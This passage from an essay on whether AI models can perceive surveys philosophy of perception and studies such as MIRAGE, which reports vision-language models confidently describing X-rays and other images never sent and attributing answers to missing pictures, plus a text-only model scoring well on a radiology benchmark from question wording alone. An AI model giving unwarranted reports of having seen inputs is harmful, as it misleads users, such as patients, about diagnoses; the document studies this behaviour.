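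A text-only model may do both, since it has far more descriptions to learn from than any person has heard. But blind people also touch, hear and move among things, so their success doesn't show how much a model could learn from words alone.

This knowledge, like a model's general knowledge of wrists, is not about any particular object. A model that knows tomatoes are usually red will be wrong about the green one on someone's kitchen table unless they mention its colour. But these guesses can be good enough to be mistaken for sight, and a text-only model has beaten image models on questions about X-rays.

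### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Some critics draw a stronger conclusion from the missing senses, which Chalmers sets out as an argument:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers focuses on the second premise. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, even its own body, and has no mental imagery. The closest example in the history of philosophy is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. God creates this man in mid-air with his eyes veiled and his limbs apart, so that he perceives nothing. Avicenna holds that the man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system that has no inputs at all and proves that there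 are infinitely many prime numbers.

Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons, including the views that all concepts derive from sensory experience, that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, and that all thought involves the body. He finds each view plausible for some thought but much less plausible for all of it. The concept of red may need sensory experience, but it is hard to see why the concept of two would.

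An opponent could still say that human thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, and that a machine without senses would only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He thinks the ordinary concept of thought isn't so closely tied to humans, and that schminking would be just as good as thinking. This is probably where the two sides disagree, and he describes his own quick arguments as "far from conclusive".

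A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and itself, but it couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black and white room. A being that could also read and write might come to think about Barack Obama or water the way most people come to think about historical figures, by picking up the words from others who have some connection to the things themselves.

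Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models don't think, but he doesn't claim that they do. If he is right, how intelligent an answer seems is a poor guide to whether the model observed anything. A model could reason impressively about the tide, the crane and the third step without having observed any of them.

### The octopus and the vector grounding problem

The critics' best-known thought experiment is about meaning. In *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen the islands, but after listening long enough it can imitate one side of the conversation. Then one islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will fail here because it has learned only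 which signals tend to follow which and cannot connect "catapult" or "rope" to anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure whether the octopus can represent the catapult, but they think the argument that it can't is too quick. Scientists form theories about things too small to see by studying the patterns those things produce, and a clever enough octopus could likewise ask what sort of world would produce these messages. They also reject the idea that a word must have a direct causal link to its object. Text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain connects cats to a model, even if it is long.

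Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address the same worry in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The older "symbol grounding problem" was about how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, not just to its users. Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors in a neural network. They point out that people use "grounding" for at least five things, including a connection to the senses and movement, relations among words, and shared understanding between speakers. In their view, the central one is referential grounding, which is whatever makes an internal state about a particular thing in the world.

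Mollo and Millière argue that what a state is about depends on its history and function. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. Similarly, if people rate a model's answers partly on whether they are true, and training keeps the internal states that lead to true answers, those states may acquire the function of tracking the world. They therefore think that some text-only models can have referential grounding, and that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor enough for it. A weakness of the argument is that people reward answers that *seem* true, so training may select states that track what convinces the raters.

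Even if Mollo and Millière are right and the octopus's word for the catapult refers to the catapult, the octopus hasn't observed the catapult, just as someone can refer to Napoleon without having seen him. If the octopus has observed anything, it is the signals on the cable. The dispute about grounding matters to whether a text-only model means anything by "The water is at the third step", but it doesn't support a claim by the model that it saw the water.

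### Whether text is a sense

If the octopus can observe signals, perhaps a text-only model has a sense whose objects are texts. Chalmers takes this proposal seriously. He distinguishes three things people associate with senses: they bring in information from outside, they come with a rich kind of experience, and they represent things in a picture-like way. Text input clearly does the first. Chalmers lets any one of the three suffice for his argument, so text counts, but he chose this generous definition to be fair to his opponents.

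The best argument for the proposal is that a language model can process the converted patches of a picture just as it processes the tokens of a text. If receiving a picture this way is sensing, it is hard to explain why receiving the sentence next to it isn't. Chalmers adds that software can write out an image file as text, and that a powerful text-only model might process that text just as well. He is tentatively inclined to say that such a model would be sensing, but leaves the question open.

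Patel and Pavlick's grids are a small example. A block of zeros with a single 1 is in effect a very crude picture, and GPT-3 received the picture itself. When it answered that the 1 was on the right, it didn't have to rely on anyone's description of the grid.

One can object that the proposal counts too many things as sensing. A pocket calculator receives "7 × 8" through its keys, and nobody thinks it senses the numbers. A defender could add that only a thinking thing can have senses, which rules out the calculator. But then the proposal depends on whether the model thinks, and Chalmers's pure thinkers suggest that a thing could think without sensing at all.

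The strawberry problem is a reason to doubt a model's reports about spelling, but not its reports about which words it received. It also suggests a further objection, that a model doesn't sense its words at all. A human reader recognises words in marks on a page, whereas a model gets its words already identified, as entries from a fixed vocabulary. This seems less like seeing words than like having someone put them into one's head, and Chalmers himself mentions "linguistic telepathy" as a comparison. But someone who listens to a poem senses it even though she can't hear how the poet spelled "grey", so a model's lack of access to letters doesn't show that it fails to sense words.

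Someone who is sure that a vision-language model doesn't see can also use the similarity between text and images to conclude that a text-only model doesn't sense text either.

Even if text is a sense, the harbour master's message doesn't let the model sense the water, unless Millikan is right about perceiving through language. But a photograph of the harbour written out as numbers would put a text-only model in the same position as a model that takes images. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is only 10,000 numbers, which fits in a modern context window. To find the third step in it, though, the model would have to keep track of positions in a long text. Larni and his colleagues tested this skill by asking models to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best model succeeded 6.75 per cent of the time.

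## Whether perception also requires constancy, exploration or experience

If perceiving something only required responding to it without inference, thermostats would perceive temperature. Philosophers who reject this conclusion have proposed stricter conditions. Some say a perceiver must keep track of an object as its appearance changes, others that it must know how its own movements would change its input, and others that it must be conscious.

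### Constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that a sensory system perceives if and only if it has perceptual constancies. When someone walks around a square table, the image on her retina changes shape, but the table still looks square to her. When she walks away from a loudspeaker, less sound reaches her ears, but she hears the music as playing at the same volume.

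Any retinal image could have come from many objects. A square table seen from a chair can produce the same image as a trapezoidal one seen from above. According to Burge, the visual system favours causes that are likely in normal surroundings and disregards others, such as tables that change shape as people walk past. Helmholtz explained such perception by unconscious inference, but Burge denies that the perceiver or her visual system reasons in such cases.

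Adams and Maher quote an example about frogs in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. Scientists once thought that certain cells in a frog's eye made it snap at any small dark spot on its retina. Later research showed that frogs respond to the size of the object rather than the size of its image. They usually ignore a small spot cast by a large, distant object, and snap at a large spot cast by a small, nearby one.

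For Burge, this is what allows a sensory state to be right or wrong about the world. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". Shivering, by contrast, responds to the animal's own temperature and doesn't represent anything outside the animal.

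An ordinary thermostat lacks constancy, because sunlight on its sensor raises the reading even if the air is no warmer. But an engineer could add a light sensor and a formula that subtracts the effect of the sun. The improved thermostat would give the same reading in sun and shade, though a bright lamp that gave off little heat could make it read too low. It seems to have a simple constancy, yet we are no more inclined to say that it perceives. Burge could answer that this kind of correction isn't a psychological capacity, but constancy was supposed to be the test of which capacities are psychological.

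Adams and Maher object that shivering can go wrong too, since an animal may shiver when its temperature hasn't dropped. They see no reason why a response should count as a representation just because its cause is further away. They also deny that variation in the retinal image can matter, since a sphere has the same outline from every side and it would be odd if people perceived cubes but not spheres. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, also argues that Burge hasn't established the distinction he needs.

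Adams and Maher add that a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. They contrast a man who can shut his mouth when he thinks he ought to with a window that can't shut itself. A vision encoder fails this test because only an outside training procedure corrects it. A whole model does better if it can look at an X-ray again and withdraw its first description.

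Burge also holds that an animal's perceptual states are, roughly, about the kinds of things that it and its ancestors dealt with when they ate, mated and found their way around. A vision-language model was trained on pictures and words and has no such history with bones. So even if its answers stay constant across different X-rays of the same wrist, Burge's account doesn't clearly imply that its internal states are about the wrist.

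### Testing models for constancy

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models, mostly with photographs and videos. The models averaged 72 per cent on constancy of shape, 59 on colour and 58 on size. Some small models scored below 20 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and since superseded, scored above 90. Larger models generally did better. The line of best fit rises by 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in weights, from about 58 per cent at 7 billion to 70 per cent at 70 billion, but size accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation between models.

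A model could pass some tests of this kind without having constancy. If a photograph shows a round plate at a slant, "round" is the right answer, but it is also a good guess about any plate. Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, which is real invariance to physical changes, or only "correlational" constancy, a by-product of what their training data happened to cover. One could test this by photographing an oval plate from the angle that makes its outline circular, with enough of the table visible to reveal the slant. A model with constancy should answer "oval", while one that relies on the usual shape of plates should answer "round".

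People would not achieve a perfect score. Adams and Maher point out that human constancy is often incomplete, so what someone perceives is a compromise between the object's real properties and the image on her retina.

### A format of its own

The American philosopher Ned Block distinguishes perception from thought by how it represents things. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he argues that perception is iconic, meaning that it represents things roughly as a picture does, and that it involves neither concepts nor sentence-like structure. Part of a picture of a cup shows part of the cup, but no part of the word "cup" stands for the handle. Part of his evidence is that babies distinguish a blue from a green more readily than two blues that differ by the same amount, months before they show any sign of having colour concepts. He concludes that perception can sort things into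 categories without using concepts.

In a vision-language model, the encoder's output is somewhat like a picture, since each visual token corresponds to a square of the image. But the language model then processes these tokens together with the words, and there may be no boundary between the picture and something like thought. If Block is right, the encoder is a better candidate for a perceiver than the model as a whole, though an encoder alone can't report anything.

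Some philosophers doubt that even human perception has a single format. Jake Quilty-Dunn, for example, argues that people track moving objects with perceptual representations that aren't iconic. If he is right, a mixture of formats in a model wouldn't be evidence against its perceiving.

### Circles, squares and watches

In 2024, leading models still failed at visual tasks that most children could do. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested whether four of them could tell if two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed and which letter of a word was circled. The models averaged less than 60 per cent, and the best of them got about three-quarters right. Simple classifiers trained on the encoders' output could solve the tasks. The output therefore still contained the information, but the language models failed to use it, much as small models failed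 to use the letter counts that probes found inside them.

Models from 2025 score fairly well on basic questions about everyday pictures, although these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. For *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 350 Reddit pictures with accompanying text and wrote three questions about what each picture showed and three about what it meant, such as whether the post was sarcastic. On the simplest visual questions, about features like colour and shape, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.5 per cent, GPT-5 87 per cent and GPT-4V, from 2023, 84 per cent. The gain over two years may be small partly because the people who labelled the pictures didn't always agree, which may make a perfect score impossible.

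Averaged over all levels of difficulty, the ten models scored 79 per cent on what the pictures showed and 71 per cent on what they meant. Li and colleagues conclude that "seeing is not understanding". In a variation on John Searle's Chinese Room, they imagine someone in a sealed room who follows manuals to describe every detail of a picture without grasping its meaning. When they counted only the pictures for which a model had answered all the visual questions correctly, its scores on meaning changed by only −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points on average. They take this as evidence that a model's grasp of meaning doesn't depend on its perception. Another possible explanation is that the models got the meaning from the accompanying text.

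The paper opens with the example of models that can describe a watch in detail but fail to draw one that shows exactly six o'clock. This is also weaker evidence about perception than it looks, because many people who can tell the time would draw a watch poorly.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, designed a task that they thought a network could solve only by taking in a whole object. They trained image classifiers to tell whether the outline of a square, set in black-and-white static, was complete or broken by a single pixel. Beyond a certain image size, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Larger networks and more training data raised that size but did not prevent the collapse. Vision Transformers, the type of network that many vision-language models use as an encoder, failed at smaller image sizes than an older type.

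Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a sealed box. A person can tell whether the box contains water or ice by feeling how cold it is, but she has to open it to see whether a coin inside shows heads. They compare the instructions for turning one thing into the other with the instructions for turning it back. Ice needs heating and water needs cooling, so the instructions differ in a way that points to a clue, temperature. A coin needs flipping either way, so the instructions are the same and there is no such clue. The "syntactic distance" between two things is the smallest possible difference between the two sets of instructions, which they put at zero for the two squares.

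However, the result depends on which instructions we allow. If the only instruction is "flip this pixel", the distance between the squares is zero, but so is the distance between any same-sized black-and-white pictures of a cat and a dog, because flipping the pixels that differ turns one into the other. If the instructions are "make this pixel black" and "make this pixel white", the distance between the squares is one. The measure therefore doesn't explain why networks can tell cats from dogs but can't tell these squares apart. Finding one wrong pixel in a large field of static is hard, and people might fail at it too.

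### Exploration

In *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argue that seeing is an activity in which a person explores her surroundings with a practical mastery of the rules by which visual input changes as she moves. For example, a table's image grows as she steps towards it and disappears when she shuts her eyes. Sound follows different rules, since shutting her eyes makes no difference to what she hears.

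Some of their evidence comes from devices that the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built for blind people. A camera controlled a grid of vibrating points on the wearer's skin. When someone else moved the camera, wearers felt only patterns on their skin. Once they could move it themselves, they learned to experience objects as being in front of them.

An obvious objection is that someone can see a field by a flash of lightning too brief for her to move her eyes. O'Regan and Noë can reply that she still knows how the view would have changed if she had moved. Block has objected that moving around may help people learn to see without being part of what seeing is.

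A model that receives one picture and answers at once doesn't explore anything. But some models can crop, enlarge and rotate a picture before they answer, as OpenAI's o3 could in April 2025. This can reveal details they would otherwise miss. For example, an older Claude model receives large X-rays only in shrunken form, which can erase a hairline crack. If it could use a tool to crop a small part of the original file, that part would fit without shrinking, and the crack might reappear.

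The model would still be exploring the picture, not the wrist. Cropping a front-view X-ray can't show the back of the bone. To explore the wrist, the model would have to get an X-ray from the clinic that shows it from another angle.

A model can use such a tool without mastering it. A model that knows what cropping does should expect a crop of the lower left corner to show what was in that corner of the original image, and should notice if the tool returns a different part. But a model might crop an image only because its training rewarded cropping, and then give the same answer it would have given without the crop.

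The same applies to querying a source again. Suppose an agent that controls a house's heating reads a temperature of 15 degrees. If it reads the sensor again immediately and gets 15, it has learned little, because a program that repeats a stored value would return the same result. If it turns on the heating, waits an hour and still gets 15, it has reason to suspect that the sensor or the heating is faulty. It has tested what it observes by acting on it, as Hacking's biologist does with her needle.

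A thermostat also turns on the heating and measures the result, so requiring only exploration wouldn't rule it out as a perceiver. O'Regan and Noë discuss a similar case, a missile that tracks an aeroplane, and are willing to say that it has mastered the rules for tracking. But they say a system is visually aware only if it also uses this mastery in thinking and planning. An agent that writes "The reading hasn't changed since I turned on the heating, so the sensor may be faulty" comes closer to meeting that condition than a thermostat does.

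### Seeing without experience

Many people would object that an agent can do all this without seeing or feeling anything, and that a system without conscious experience only detects things. The philosopher Declan Smithies argues in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that unconscious perception can't justify beliefs. If he is right and models aren't conscious, no model is justified in the way a person is when she says "I can see a break".

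The best-known evidence on the other side comes from blindsight. Some people with damage to the part of the brain that first receives visual signals say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but still respond to what is there. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He could point to lights in his blind area and tell an X from an O far more accurately than chance would predict, though he thought he was guessing. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described another patient, T.N., who was blind after strokes but walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any.

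People with normal sight also seem to perceive things unconsciously. In experiments by Anthony Marcel in the early 1980s, a word that viewers said they hadn't seen still helped them recognise a related word.

The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that blindsight patients may have faint conscious vision that they hesitate to call seeing. People in the experiments with hidden words may also have denied seeing the words just out of caution. Even if blindsight patients have no conscious vision, one can say that D.B.'s brain detected the lights while D.B. himself only guessed. T.N. is harder to describe this way, since he wasn't guessing when he walked around the obstacles.

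Burge and Block both accept unconscious perception. Burge tells Muñoz-Suárez that much of what happens in perception is unconscious and too fast for introspection. He also separates what a person perceives from how it feels, so two people could both see a fire engine as red even if red looked different to each of them. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* answers Burge from the standpoint of relational theories, which hold that seeing is a relation to the object itself and that hallucination lacks this relation.

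Blindsight is almost the opposite of a mirage. D.B. denied seeing objects that affected his answers, while a model that describes a missing X-ray claims to see an object that didn't affect its answer. In both cases, reports about seeing an object are a poor guide to whether it affected the answer.

### Signs of consciousness in perception

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) list 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. Several indicators concern perception, and the right-hand column applies these to the common design for a vision-language model.

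| Indicator | Source | Common vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of input that loops back on itself | Recurrent processing theory | Usually absent, since the encoder makes one pass |
| Organised, integrated representation of a scene | Recurrent processing theory | Partly plausible, since the encoder relates patches to one another |
| Perception that is generative, noisy or influenced from above | Higher-order theories | Mostly absent from the encoder |
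| Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | Higher-order theories | Doubtful, given mirages |
| Predictive coding of input | Predictive processing | Not part of the usual design |
| A model of how its outputs change its inputs | Theories of embodiment | Possible in agents and robots |

The last indicator closely resembles O'Regan and Noë's condition, so if the working hypothesis is right, meeting that condition would also be some evidence that an agent is conscious. Butlin and his colleagues concluded in 2023 that no existing system seemed to be conscious, but that nothing obvious prevented engineers from building systems with these properties. Their conclusion doesn't cover the agents of 2026. The later journal version, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence that a system is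 conscious, rather than as pass-or-fail tests.

### Taking "read" and "saw" at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that it is a mistake to start from theories like these. A biologist can find frogs to study without a theory of what makes something a frog. Likewise, they say, anyone who talks to ChatGPT can observe that it understands and answers questions, and that it will "read over your work" if asked to edit an essay. From such observations they conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and goals.

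They defend this starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and would put people's accuracy at "well over 99%". They also deny that people are speaking loosely. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry. But if she says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London, and the friend asks whether ChatGPT really tells people things, she will say yes and describe the directions.

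"Read" seems to pass this test. A user who says that Claude read her contract may well stand by the word and mention the error Claude found. But someone who says that a supermarket scanner read a barcode would too, and nobody thinks the scanner has a mind. The test may show that people mean "read" literally without showing that they mean more than taking in the text. "Saw" is less clear, because some people who say that a model saw their X-ray might switch to "It processed the image" if pressed.

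Taking these words at face value also doesn't make every report true. If the user learns that her contract never reached the model, she will stop saying that Claude read it, even if she still thinks Claude can read. People's talent for detecting minds can't tell her whether the file arrived, because the conversation could be the same either way. Cappelen and Dever's argument therefore supports the claim that models can read, but it gives no reason to believe a model when it says "I have read your contract" on a particular occasion.

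Cappelen and Dever go further and propose that a model's tendency to continue a text in a certain way may itself be a form of "seeing" what the world is like. On this view, a model that answers that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar has in a sense looked, using a faculty that people lack. But if this were enough for seeing, the chatbot that never received the woman's X-ray could claim to have seen her fracture, because it also tended to write "radius". Cappelen and Dever could limit the proposal to facts that shaped the training data, so that the model could "see" what the capital of Mongolia is but not the state of a stranger's wrist.

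### Moral status

In *Perception* (2014), Burge names two marks of a mind, consciousness and representation, and counts perception as the most primitive kind of representation. A model that met his conditions for perception would therefore have representation, but it might lack consciousness, the mark that many people think matters morally.

According to sentientism, a widely held view in ethics, a being matters for its own sake only if it can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Burge holds that pains, in themselves, are neither accurate nor inaccurate, so they aren't perceptions in his sense. A creature could suffer without perceiving anything around it. If unconscious perception is possible, a machine could also perceive its surroundings without being able to suffer. For a sentientist, then, evidence that a model perceives X-rays is little help in deciding how people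 should treat it.

If perception requires experience, then anything that perceives is conscious. Nobody could then show that a model perceives without first showing that it is conscious, and tests of circles, plates and squares can't show that.

Conscious vision may not be enough either. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or other emotion. He thinks it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan for a trivial reason, but a strict sentientist would have to say that nothing can be good or bad for one.

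Some kinds of agency might also give a being moral status even without consciousness, which Long, Sebo and colleagues treat as a realistic possibility in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). Perception would then matter indirectly, because an agent that pursues goals in the world needs to find out what is happening there. A vision encoder that only turned pictures into vectors would have no goals, so it would not gain moral status this way.

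Cappelen and Dever write that their conclusion has "massive moral, social and political implications", but they deliberately leave consciousness out of their book. Even if they are right that a chatbot reads essays and has goals, a sentientist would still need to know whether it feels anything. If it doesn't, then for the sentientist, switching off its camera makes its reports less reliable but does not harm it.

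## Testing image reports by removing or changing the image

The simplest test of image reports is to ask a model about a picture without sending one. If the model describes one anyway, its report is unwarranted on any theory of perception.

### Questions about missing pictures

In *MIRAGE*, a March 2026 preprint, Asadi and colleagues put together 200 questions of this kind, ten in each of 20 categories that included chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions as plain text, with no other instructions and no mention that a picture was missing. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time.

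The descriptions could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that matched its answer.

The researchers had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing picture or expressed any uncertainty, and they counted every other response as a mirage. The mirage rate therefore measures how often models leave out such a warning, and a one-word answer such as "Red" would count as much as a full radiology report.

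*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared this scoring method with human judgement, using the same instructions but a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. Two people labelled 420 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge flagged 96 per cent of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 48 per cent of its flags. Many of the flagged responses were about a wrong picture, not a missing one, and the judge wasn't told what the model had received. The method may be more accurate for Asadi's questions, where any description of a picture is made up.

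Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but disease diagnoses together outnumbered both. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

This fits the hypothesis in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that models fill in the missing picture from the question. The paper writes the resulting answer as a weighted average over possible pictures v:

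p(a | q, no picture) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

Here p(v | q) is the probability that the model's training gives to picture v, given question q. People rarely photograph an unremarkable mole and publish it with a question, so the typical picture shows something wrong. If 70 per cent of the mole pictures that the model associates with a question show melanoma, and it would recognise melanoma in all of them, it should answer "melanoma" about 70 per cent of the time when no picture arrives. The formula is an assumption about how models answer without a picture, and nobody has shown that they calculate anything like it.

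### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Developers usually measure how well models understand pictures by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six of these benchmarks, with and without the pictures. They divided the score without pictures by the score with them and called the result the "mirage score". On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the pictures.

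This ratio makes the models look blinder than they are, because guessing alone earns points. One of the six benchmarks consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that got 70 per cent of them right with the images and tossed a coin without them would score about 50 per cent blind, and so "keep" 71 per cent of its accuracy. We can correct for this by subtracting the chance score c from both figures:

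share kept above chance = (accuracy without pictures − c) / (accuracy with pictures − c)

The correction reduces the coin-tosser's score to zero. It also makes a large difference on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 university-level questions with four options each. Asadi and colleagues report the figures in the first two columns below, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Without pictures | With pictures | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
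|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The effect is smaller after the correction but still substantial. All three models scored about 20 to 25 points above chance without pictures, even though MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that a text-only model could solve.

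How much an image helps also depends heavily on the subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 12 per cent accuracy on questions about scanned documents without the image and 89 per cent with it. On expert medical questions, their average rose only from 41 to 43 per cent. The medical questions often describe a patient's symptoms at length, and a doctor might also answer many of them without the image. It is fine for a model to do the same unless it then attributes its answer to the image. Asadi and colleagues found that models often did this, describing an image from which their chosen answer would follow.

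The researchers also repeated three of the benchmarks with GPT-5.1, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess and its reason. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that models have two ways of answering without a picture, guessing deliberately and acting as if they had the picture, and that the second draws on hidden patterns in the questions that the first misses. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) also proposes two mechanisms, but they are answering from the text alone and constructing a false image internally. The experiment with GPT-5.1 is weak evidence for two modes, since it involved only one model and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which may itself have changed the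 answers. The result still matters to benchmark makers, because many of them look for questions that don't need a picture by asking a model to guess, and this will miss some.

### The model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only model with 3 billion weights and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it hadn't been trained on, the model scored higher than every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and on average more than 10 per cent higher than radiologists. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to the missing X-rays.

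The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned from the training questions to predict the answer from the wording of a question and its options. For example, if the correct option tended to be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, a model could learn to pick it without knowing any medicine. The radiologists had not practised on those questions and were presumably trying to answer from the X-rays.

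The result shows that a model can get a top score on this benchmark without seeing any images, but it provides little evidence about how well radiologists or vision-language models read X-rays. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* quotes Hongye Zeng, a radiology researcher who wasn't involved in the study, calling for tests that can distinguish "seeing" a disease from "reading" the clinical context.

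### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for removing benchmark questions that models can answer without the pictures. Every model in a comparison first takes the benchmark with the pictures removed. The researchers then discard each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the pictures restored.

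On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 questions correctly without the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 and Gemini 3 Pro 772. Removing every question that at least one of these models answered correctly left 428 of the original 1,730. The same procedure cut MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, from 2,000 to 514, and MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, from 1,042 to 240.

Many of the discarded questions may have been good. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent. A benchmark of 1,730 questions whose wording contained no clues to the answers would therefore shrink to about 730. Adding more guessing models would remove still more questions, and with ten models only about 97 would remain.

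*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applied the same rule to its own questions with its five models. The rule flagged 61 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 86 per cent of the yes-or-no questions, whereas independent guessing would have flagged 70 and 97 per cent respectively. The models did worse than guessers partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. But they also answered 17.5 per cent of the other open-ended questions correctly, which is much better evidence that some questions give away their answers, because lucky guesses are rare when there are no options to choose from.

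The procedure also removes easy questions. If a patient's symptoms suggest a common fracture and the X-ray shows it plainly, a model may be able to answer from either. B-Clean discards the question because the symptoms are enough to answer it, so the model gets no credit even if it can read the X-ray. The remaining questions are likely to be harder on average, and scores may fall for this reason alone.

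On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0 to 67.1 per cent after cleaning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from picking at random among five options. The score can fall below chance because cleaning left only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the picture. If it ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero. A score of 15.4 per cent suggests that it often kept a wrong answer after receiving the picture, a sign that it made little use of those pictures. But the score doesn't measure how well it would read an ordinary set of microscope images.

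Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models included. Cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, so it can affect which model a hospital would choose. A less aggressive version would ask each question several times without the image, shuffle the options each time, and discard only the questions that models answered correctly more often than expected by chance.

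### Whether the model is playing along

The prompt "Please interpret this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray. A model that receives it without an image may treat it as a request for a sample report, much as a drama student told to describe the view from the window will describe one even in a room without windows. If so, the model isn't claiming to have seen anything, and the researchers are wrong to treat its answer as such a claim.

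The objection is strongest against the findings about disease. The prompts in that experiment began with "number of image attachments: 1", imitating the information that software adds when someone attaches a file. This false statement gave the model some reason to respond as if it had received an image. The prompts also asked for a "final diagnosis", which encouraged the model to give one. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without the false statement, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would invent a disease in response to a more neutral question.

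Wording also affected the main test. Consumer chat products noticed missing pictures more often than the same companies' models did when the researchers used the models directly. Adding the text "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage. A standard instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' mirage rates to between 90 and 100 per cent.

However, a model that plays along can still say that it is doing so. It could begin with "Here is what a normal report might look like", which Asadi and colleagues wouldn't count as a mirage because their definition excludes answers that acknowledge an assumption. The woman whose wrist X-ray failed to upload would send the same message that someone wanting a sample report might send, and she can't tell an invented report from a reading of her X-ray. A false attachment count is also realistic, since software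 could easily record a file as attached and then fail to deliver it.

The experiment with GPT-5.1 is a further reason for doubt. The model's accuracy fell when it was told there was no picture, which shouldn't have made much difference if it had already detected that the picture was missing and was only pretending to see one. The request for a reason may also have contributed to the drop.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to accuse the model of lying or conclude that it believed it had a picture, but it doesn't make the report any more warranted. If the model writes "The X-ray shows clear lungs" without qualification, the reader will take it as an observation, even though nothing the model received supports it.

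### OpenAI's missing-image test

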